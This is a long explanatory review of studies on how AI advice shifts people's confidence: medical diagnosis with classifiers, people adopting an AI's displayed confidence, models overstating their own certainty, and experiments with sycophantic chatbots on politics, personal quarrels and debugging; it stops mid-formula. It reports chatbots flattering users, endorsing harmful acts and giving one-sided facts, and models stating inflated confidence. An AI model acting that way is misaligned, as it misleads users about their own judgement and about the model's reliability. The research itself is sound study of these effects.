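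Other experiments found shifts in the same directions, but their relative sizes differed. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), confidence tended to rise when the AI matched a participant's first answer. After a mismatch it fell, though less among people who switched to the AI's answer than among those who didn't. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of AIs. With three advisers, confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 scale points on three tasks when the panel was unanimous, and fell by 0.21 to 0.23 points when it was split. If the advisers share their errors, as Kohli's nine models did, their agreement deserves less weight than people seem to give it.

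Professionals' stated trust in AI can differ from how they act in experiments. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 50.8% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The dermatologists, by contrast, gave up their diagnosis in more than 40% of disagreements with the AI.

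### Does it matter whether the AI is right?

Ideally, good advice would move people's confidence more than bad advice. Maron and colleagues' results can be split by who was right at first:

| First answers | Share of cases | Classifier's displayed confidence | Doctors' confidence before | Doctors' confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 74.5% | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 35.8% | 62.3% | 69.8% |
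| Only the classifier right | 27% | 65.4% | 60.8% | 46.0% |
| Only the doctor right | 10% | 32.9% | 63.2% | 47.9% |

The doctors became more confident when the classifier agreed with them, even when both were wrong, though the increase was smaller than when both were right. Disagreement lowered their confidence by about 15 points whether or not the classifier was right. This is surprising, because the classifier's displayed confidence was a strong clue to whether it was right. It was twice as high in the disagreements the classifier got right as in those it got wrong. The doctors did make some use of this clue when deciding whether to switch answers. The classifier's confidence averaged 63.3% where they switched and 53.7% where they didn't.

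Despite this, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better after they saw the classifier's verdicts. Beforehand, they were 6.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and afterwards they were 19.5 points more confident. When doctor and classifier had agreed, they were right 87% of the time, but when they had disagreed, the doctors' final answers were right only about half the time. So even a doctor who could not tell the classifier's good verdicts from its bad ones was justified in feeling more confident after agreement than after disagreement.

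The sample was only twelve dermatologists, all co-authors of the paper. They rated their certainty from 0 to 10, so a rating of 79% doesn't necessarily mean they expected to be right 79% of the time. The ratings can show whether the doctors were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but not whether they were overconfident.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with doctors. In it, 21 endoscopists watched 504 videos of bowel growths, first without an AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 3.5 where the AI was right and fell by a factor of 1.9 where it was wrong. The AI displayed no percentage, but its diagnosis could change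 from frame to frame, and the doctors tended to treat these changes as a sign of uncertainty. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its diagnosis in 28% of cases if they thought its confidence was very low and in 89% if they thought it was very high.

The endoscopists' confidence was also a better guide to whether their diagnoses were correct when they used the AI. Without it, they were right in 64% of cases when they had very low confidence and 85% when they had very high confidence. With it, the figures were 54% and 88%.

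People do not always feel sure when they have good reason to. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who correctly rejected bad advice were more confident than those who ended up with a wrong answer, but participants who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one were not. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants reversed 29.5% of the visual judgements that advisers contradicted. They did so more often when their first choice had been wrong, so they seem to have had some sense of which answers to give up.

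In other cases, confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay in X-ray images, first without AI and then with it. All three groups became more confident, but only the students became significantly more accurate. The radiologists' accuracy, if anything, fell slightly. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest changes in accuracy.

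Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that ten trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output, raising it more often than lowering it. They note that nobody did a second reading without the AI, so the study can't isolate the AI's effect. Part of any rise may come from looking at the same images twice. Colombatto (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants saw advice from generative AI. Seeing the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people forecasting sports results were more confident when they had extra information, and slightly more so when it was labeled as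 coming from an AI rather than a human expert.

An AI's agreement is good evidence only if the AI reached its answer independently, and some ways of using it prevent that. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians listed three possible diagnoses for a patient either before or after an AI tool produced its own list. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of the sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it went second and had the clinician's list as input. Almost all the clinicians in both groups (96% and 97%) said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident. But for those who went first, much of the agreement may have come from the AI repeating the diagnoses they had given it.

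### When people take over the AI's confidence

The effects described so far come mostly from the AI's answer. The percentage displayed with the answer may also affect people's confidence, even on questions where the AI offers no help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence in their own judgement moves toward the confidence that an AI displays.

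In one study, 270 people in the United States predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. For every prediction, they moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were of it, from 51% to 100%.

The AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. A third of the participants made the final decision with the AI as an adviser. For another third, either the participant or the AI decided, depending on which was more confident. The rest only watched the AI decide. In each group, half the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right.

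In the second stage, participants rated their confidence in their own answer to each question before they saw the AI's answer. Any effect of the AI on these ratings must therefore have carried over from earlier questions.

Li and colleagues calculated how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first stage to the second, which is probably about two percentage points if the whole sample's standard deviation was similar to the adviser group's 5.2 points. In the third stage, without the AI, the distance was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched the AI seem to have been affected.

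People's confidence shifted less toward the AI's when they received feedback on whether they were right. Without feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while the AI was present and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and the remaining difference of 0.18 in the last stage was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback drawing people's confidence toward their own accuracy instead.

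For most participants, moving toward the AI's confidence made their own calibration worse. The AI's stated confidence of 80% matched its accuracy, but participants were right only about 64% of the time on their own, and this didn't change between stages. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move toward 80% worsened their calibration. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so they could improve by moving toward it. The remaining 44 were underconfident and could also improve, provided they didn't move too far. In the first stage, more accurate participants also tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable in the later stages.

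Among participants advised by the AI, those with larger calibration errors more often stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34), and their final decisions were somewhat less accurate. They were also less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. These are only correlations, but they make sense because people who are too sure of themselves ignore advice, whether good or bad.

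Confidence in the final decision moved much closer to the AI's. In the adviser group, it was 3.0 points away on average, compared with 7.9 points for confidence in the first answer. This is largely reasonable, because someone who adopts a well-calibrated AI's answer can use its percentage as an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

The evidence that people's confidence in their own answers aligns with the AI's is weaker than it looks, because every participant saw an AI that displayed about 80% confidence. Practice alone might have made people more confident, and since most started below 80%, that would also have brought them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI came down, which practice wouldn't explain. But regression to the mean could, since people who give unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give more ordinary ones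 in the next. A comparison with an AI that displayed 60% confidence would be a much better test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may have raised confidence. Alignment is still plausible, since earlier experiments they cite found that the confidence of people working in pairs also converges.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots often don't state their confidence as a percentage, so readers must judge from the text how far to believe an answer. But the model computes a probability for each possible answer, and this internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers.

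The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not rate answers of their own. The models' internal confidence had a sensitivity of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates of participants who read the ordinary explanations had a sensitivity of only 0.59 to 0.60.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers selected them to cover the range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, and the two models that answered these questions were right on only 50% and 55% of them. Anyone who expected a higher success rate would have rated the answers too highly. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling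 right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at recognizing the right ones. Their sensitivity to whether an answer was right was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, so better wording is a possible remedy.

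Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the AI's reasoning. When they answered the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. When they chose a different answer from the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. In practice, their confidence in their own answers depended largely on how convincing they found the AI's answers.

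### Models overstate their own confidence

Asking an AI for its confidence as a percentage helps only if the percentage is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and state how likely they were to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

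The models showed a hard-easy effect like the one in people, though it isn't visible in the average. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. The researchers also had them guess the age at which a person would die and estimate the chance of being close, which can be checked against life tables. When a guess had to be within a year of the actual age, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

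Models that reason before answering stated confidence much closer to their actual accuracy on the life-expectancy task as a whole. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their probability of being right averaged 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the 9-point gap may not apply to the assistants people use now.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models reported 16 to 27 points more confidence on average in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Their confidence was better calibrated when the answer appeared to come from the user.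 Asking a chatbot how sure it is of what it just wrote may therefore produce a higher and less accurate figure than pasting the same answer into a message and asking for an assessment.

If a model's stated confidence is wrong, users who take it at face value will have the wrong confidence too. Suppose an AI states 88% confidence in answers to yes-or-no questions that are right 79% of the time, and a user who is 60% sure of her own answer treats the AI's answer as independent of hers. If the AI agrees with her, she will be 92% sure by Bayes' rule when she should be 85% sure. If it disagrees, she will switch to its answer and be 83% sure of it instead of 71%. The error is larger when she switches because her confidence in the new answer comes entirely from the AI, against her own judgement.

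## Do flattering chatbots make people surer they are right?

Unlike a label on a skin image, a chatbot can encourage a user by praising her reasoning, supplying arguments she hadn't thought of and leaving out opposing arguments. To measure the effect, several research groups have instructed chatbots to side with whoever is talking to them. People who talked to these chatbots ended up surer of their opinions, or of having behaved well, than people who talked to a critical chatbot. It is harder to establish how much of the difference comes from the flattery, and whether the extra certainty is a mistake.

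### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control, and to question a second group's views and open them up to other perspectives. They gave it no instructions for a third group. A fourth, control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their attitude. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration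 and universal healthcare.

The flattering chatbot made people more certain and more extreme. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports increases of 4.04 percentage points in certainty and 2.68 in extremity. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the people who had talked about pets. Iyer summarized the September 2025 version of the paper and mentions no effect of disagreement on certainty, but the paper's abstract reports that certainty fell too.

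These shifts are small, as one would expect on subjects that people have argued about for years. If the 2.68 points are also measured against the control group, the flattering and disagreeable chatbots left people about 5 points apart in extremity, and nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeable chatbot moderating people's views. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

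### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels between people instead of politics. They began by measuring how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, approve of what a user has done or plans to do:

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly don't)

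For 3,027 requests for personal advice, human answers from Reddit and professional columnists had an endorsement rate of 39%. The models' average was "48%" higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The forum sided with the poster in none of them.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* accordingly describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm someone's view. But the figure must be a difference in percentage points. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), it averages the results for the advice requests and the Reddit posts. On the Reddit posts, the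 models endorsed the user 51% of the time and humans never did, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time and humans 39%, so the models did so more than twice as often.

The figure for humans is 0% by design, because the researchers picked posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The 87% leaves out every reply that didn't clearly take a side, and the median model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies. The paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also calculates explicit endorsements as a share of all replies. By that count, two of the smaller models endorsed users less often than humans did, while the other models still endorsed them more often.

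On average, the models endorsed 47% of a third set of 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

### Quarrels, imagined and real

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged that each poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a single reply that either defended them, as GPT-4o had, or criticized them using the forum's arguments.

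In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Afterwards participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right or wrong their behaviour had been. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The researchers averaged these three ratings. The table shows how much people who got the flattering reply differed from those who got the critical one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

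| Experiment | Participants | Rated themselves more right by | Less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.36) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.75) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After the critical reply, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after the flattering reply.

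The effects are smallest for real conflicts, even though those participants had a whole conversation with the chatbot and the others read only one reply. Someone imagining a stranger's dispute knows only a few paragraphs about it, so an outside opinion has a lot of influence. People who lived through a quarrel can compare what the chatbot writes with their own memories.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply or a group that got no reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The published percentages imply that people in the live chat rated their behaviour at about 4.2 after the critical chatbot and 5.2 after the flattering one, but nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

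Cheng and colleagues have evidence that the flattering chatbot was realistic. In the preprint, they gave the participants' conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 and had each model write the next reply. Both endorsed the user about as often as the flattering chatbot had, though the conversations already contained the experimental chatbot's replies, which may have influenced the new ones. The critical chatbot, which disapproved of everybody, is unlike anything people normally use. The experiment therefore compares a nearly ordinary assistant with an unusually harsh one. The gap would probably be smaller if the critical chatbot were replaced with a fair-minded adviser that sometimes sides with the user.

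### One-sided facts or validation?

A flattering chatbot gives users reasons to think they are right and makes them feel good about thinking so. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separated these two effects. Some participants talked to a flattering or disagreeable chatbot that supplied facts about the topic. Others talked to one that validated or disagreed with them without supplying facts.

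When the chatbots supplied facts, people's views ended up more extreme after talking to the flattering one than after talking to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots didn't supply facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the effect on certainty and extremity comes from presenting facts one-sidedly, while people's enjoyment of the conversation comes from validation.

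This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Unlike a compliment, a fact can be evidence about gun control. Suppose six independent facts bear on a yes-or-no question, three on each side, and each doubles the odds of the side it supports. A user who is 60% sure and hears all six should stay at 60%. If she hears only the three that favour her side and takes them for a fair sample, her odds rise from 1.5 to 12 and her confidence to 92%, even though all three are true. Batista and Griffiths' chatbot misled people about number rules in the same way, by choosing examples that fitted their guesses.

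The experiment leaves some doubt about the role of facts. Both comparisons are between a flattering and a disagreeable chatbot, so the facts may have worked partly by making the disagreeable one more persuasive. Finding a detectable difference with facts but not without them is also weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the difference is larger with facts.

Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that content matters more than tone. In their first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like, but the tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, participants trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it, but it didn't influence them more. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the flattering chatbot's messages mentioned the other person's point of view,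 far fewer than the critical chatbot's, which is much like leaving the opposing facts out of a political argument.

This kind of flattery doesn't have to sound like flattery. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his behaviour unconventional and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Removing the compliments from such a reply would make it less pleasant, but probably not much less persuasive.

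Validation may still matter more in quarrels than in politics. People who ask whether they behaved badly often want an outsider's verdict, and "you did nothing wrong" gives them one even without reasons. If the outsider is honest, the verdict is also evidence that they behaved well. Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reasons, so Rathje and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to quarrels.

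### Do people notice?

Rathje and colleagues found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. A rational user who knew that a chatbot agreed with everybody would ignore its agreement, but most participants don't seem to have realized that the flattering chatbots did this.

Cheng and colleagues found that, after the live chat, participants described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of comments on the flattering version and 8% of comments on the critical one. This is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the two versions apart, because more than nine in ten comments didn't mention objectivity. More tellingly, in the second experiment the flattering reply had a larger effect on people who considered its author objective. This fits the idea that people are misled because they mistake a reply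 that takes their side for a neutral judgment. But they may also have considered the author objective because the reply had already convinced them.

People who know that chatbots flatter may not notice when one does. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students each worked with two chatbots in turn, one more sycophantic than the other. In interviews, half of the students said they had seen everyday chatbots contradict themselves to agree with users. Yet only seven mentioned agreeableness when describing how the two experimental chatbots differed. Several others attributed the difference to their own questions. One student thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked it open-ended questions.

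### Is the extra certainty overconfidence?

Rathje and colleagues put "overconfidence" in their title, but they measured certainty about political attitudes, which can't be scored as right or wrong. When such an attitude rests on a factual claim, researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing whether the claim is true. Suppose 50 people believe that a law would reduce murders and 50 believe that it wouldn't. Exactly half of them are right, whatever the law's effect. If they are 70% confident on average, they are overconfident by 20 points, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone and raises the average to 74% increases their overconfidence to 24 points. Rathje and colleagues had a fairly even balance of Democrats and Republicans, so this reasoning would apply if they had asked how likely such a claim was to be true. They asked instead how much participants agreed and how certain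 they were, and those answers can't be converted into probabilities.

Flattering chatbots also inflated people's belief that they are better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This comes closer to showing an error, although nobody tested how intelligent or empathetic the participants were. People tend to rate themselves above average on such traits, and a large group of ordinary people can't on average be much better than average. If these participants already rated themselves too highly as a group, flattery moved them further from the truth. But this would be overplacement, which means overrating oneself relative to others, and it is little evidence of whether people misjudge their individual answers or beliefs.

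A similar argument applies to Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The chatbots were assigned at random, so the two groups should have behaved about equally well in their quarrels. But the flattered group rated its own behaviour a full point higher than the criticized group rated theirs. If both groups used the scale in the same way, at least one must have been wrong on average. The experiment can't show whether the flattered group judged itself too kindly, the criticized group too harshly, or both.

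The imagined disputes can at least be checked against the forum's verdict, and by that standard the flattered participants were wrong. But the verdicts of Reddit users are opinions too, and GPT-4o had disagreed with them in all four cases, so these may have been closer calls than most. Participants also rated how right the behaviour was, not how sure they were of their judgement.

### Novices with a faulty program

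Of these three projects, only Bo and colleagues' tested beliefs that could be checked against known answers. Their 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had to fix two programs that train a prediction model, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots were built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had planted four errors in each program.

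Before and after 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot, the students rated 12 statements about the program, half of them true, on a slider from −100 (sure it's false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (sure it's true). Before they started, they also wrote down their theories of what was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to share these with the chatbot. In trial runs, requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had produced similar answers from both chatbots, because such requests gave the sycophantic one no belief to agree with.

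Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the prediction model with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They relied on both about equally often, but were more often wrong to rely on the sycophantic one. One student told it a mistaken theory, received irrelevant code, and spent the session trying to get that code to run. Making an ordinary assistant less sycophantic may help less than this gap suggests, because a separate model that could see the solutions had told both chatbots about the user's misconceptions. This made the less sycophantic one unusually well placed to correct them.

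The number of statements that students judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but their confidence-weighted accuracy was about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot, after adjustment for starting scores and other factors. Bo and colleagues define this measure as the average slider position, counted as positive when it leans toward the right answer and negative when it leans toward the wrong one. The gap was much smaller for students who used chatbots heavily in daily life, though with so few participants that could easily be chance.

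The higher score does not necessarily mean better calibration, although Bo and colleagues interpret it that way. Someone who is right about 60% of the statements scores 20 by pushing every slider all the way, but only 4 by setting each one to 20, which would correspond to 60% confidence. Greater confidence raises the score as long as people are right more than half the time, even if they are already too sure.

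Students' initially wrong beliefs moved significantly toward the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot, but not with the sycophantic one. Initially right beliefs barely changed with either. People who lose confidence in their wrong answers and keep it in their right ones are better at judging their own accuracy by most measures, so this is evidence that flattery can leave people with poorer calibration than they would otherwise have had.

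In Bo and colleagues' study, students' overall score didn't change significantly with the sycophantic chatbot, and they didn't report that it made them more confident in their ideas than the other chatbot did. The study therefore isn't evidence that flattery made them more overconfident than before, although Bo and colleagues write that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. The harm was that students missed corrections. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared four chatbot personas and also found that average confidence didn't depend on the chatbot's manner.

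In Batista and Griffiths' number game, by contrast, confidence rose when the chatbot chose confirming examples, even among people who never found the rule. This may be because participants learned about the rule only through the chatbot, whereas the students could run their program after each change and see its accuracy. The students correctly rated their progress lower with the sycophantic chatbot.

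## Does an ordinary assistant push people further into their own views?

Most experiments on flattery compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. Someone wondering whether to consult an assistant at all needs a comparison between an ordinary assistant and no assistant.

Comparing a flattering assistant with an ordinary one can give the opposite answer from comparing it with no assistant. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 80 out of 100 on average and opponents rate it 20. After talking to an ordinary assistant, they rate it 74 and 26, and after talking to a flattering one, 79 and 21. The flattering assistant left the two sides 10 points further apart than the ordinary one did, but 2 points closer together than they would have been with no assistant. An experiment with only the two chatbots would have found that flattery polarizes people, even though neither side became more extreme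 on average.

Earlier results for ordinary chatbots are mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot did not make people's political views significantly more extreme, but in the 2-4-6 task, GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence without being told to confirm their guesses. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann (last revised October 2026), reports a much broader test.

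### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decision tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and estimating a tax bill. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

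After reading about a decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or first talked to one of two chatbots, a default version or a more sycophantic one. Everyone made at least three decisions in each of these three conditions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the only difference between them was that the more sycophantic version had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each conversation opened with a prepared message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message, but only 14% did.

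The main measure is divergence, the difference between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean, divergence grows:

change in divergence = (change in the average choice of people leaning up) − (change in the average choice of people leaning down)

Each change is the difference between choices made with a chat and choices made without one, measured in standard deviations of the choices made without one. For example, if the standard deviation is $1, people who lean towards generosity might give the stranger $2.00 on average without a chat and $1.90 with one, while the others give $1.00 without a chat and $1.10 with one. The change in divergence is then −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20 standard deviations, so the groups have converged.

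### Opposite-leaning people moved closer together

The default chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann had another AI model read the conversations and list the considerations the chatbot raised, and 62% of these considerations supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chat narrowed the gap between the opposite-leaning groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chat. The two groups moved by similar amounts.

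The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The divergence between groups was at least marginally significant in only one task, which asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tasks.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning. The groups' choices were only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Overall, the extra sycophancy stopped the groups' choices from converging but did not drive them apart. GPT-4o still brought the groups closer together with the sycophantic instruction, but GPT-5.2 did not.

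Few experts expected this convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the default chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. Only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the actual effect. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

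Part of the convergence may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as voting or not voting. If a chat merely makes people's choices more erratic, some in each group will switch to the other option, and the groups will look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations but remained highly statistically significant.

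Convergence isn't always an improvement, either. Two people estimating the same tax bill should agree, but two people deciding how much to give a stranger may reasonably choose differently because they have different values. An assistant that moves both towards the middle could leave each with a choice that suits them less. Only the tasks with a correct answer can show whether people's judgement improved.

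### Did confidence rise in step with accuracy?

After each decision, participants rated how certain they were that the best choice was within a small margin of their own, such as 10 cents either side of the amount they gave. In tasks with more than two options, they also rated how certain they were that the best choice was on one side of a fixed threshold, such as above $1.50. The researchers used this second rating to calculate whether people who initially leaned in opposite directions became more certain of those directions.

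The table shows each chatbot's effects compared with no chat, in standard deviations. Where two figures appear, they come from analyses with and without adjustment for differences between tasks and between people.

| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in choices | −0.21 to −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Divergence in confidence about the initial direction | −0.05 to −0.07 | +0.12 |
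| Certainty about the final decision, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 to +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final decision, other tasks | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.19 to +0.20 |
| Size of error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 |

After talking to the default chatbot, people were more certain of their final decisions, even though those decisions had moved away from their initial leanings. Greater confidence after a chat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more entrenched in their initial views.

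The more sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, left the two groups' choices about as far apart as they were without a chat, but made the groups more confident in their opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that even this chatbot does not make people diverge, but that holds only for their choices.

On the tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by about 0.15. The first figure is measured against the usual spread in errors and the second against the usual spread in certainty ratings, so comparing them cannot show whether people became more or less overconfident.

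Answering this would require comparing how certain people were with how often the correct answer fell within the margin they were rating. The paper's appendix reports average error and average certainty, but not how often the correct answer fell within that margin. Average error can't be used instead, because it can fall when very wrong guesses become less wrong, even if no more guesses are close to the correct answer.

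Comparing the two chatbots is a little more informative. The more sycophantic one raised certainty on these tasks at least as much as the default one did, but its effect on errors was smaller and, in the adjusted analysis, not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with flattery making people surer without making them more accurate. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference in accuracy between the chatbots was not significant at the 5% level.

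### Do users discount the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think choices converged because the chatbot gave people useful information. In conversations with the default chatbot, choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more checkable facts. In tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than flattering language did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided facts influence opinions more than validation does.

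These are only correlations, and some of the benefit may have come from extra time to think, since people in the no-chat condition went straight to their decision. The researchers found no link between convergence and the length of the chat, but participants had to talk for between two and a half and four minutes, so chat length varied little and a link would have been hard to detect.

If the information was slanted towards each user's leaning, it is less obvious why it didn't push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and correct for it. In their model, the AI has an honest estimate, s, of the best choice and shifts it towards the user's leaning:

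message = s + β × d

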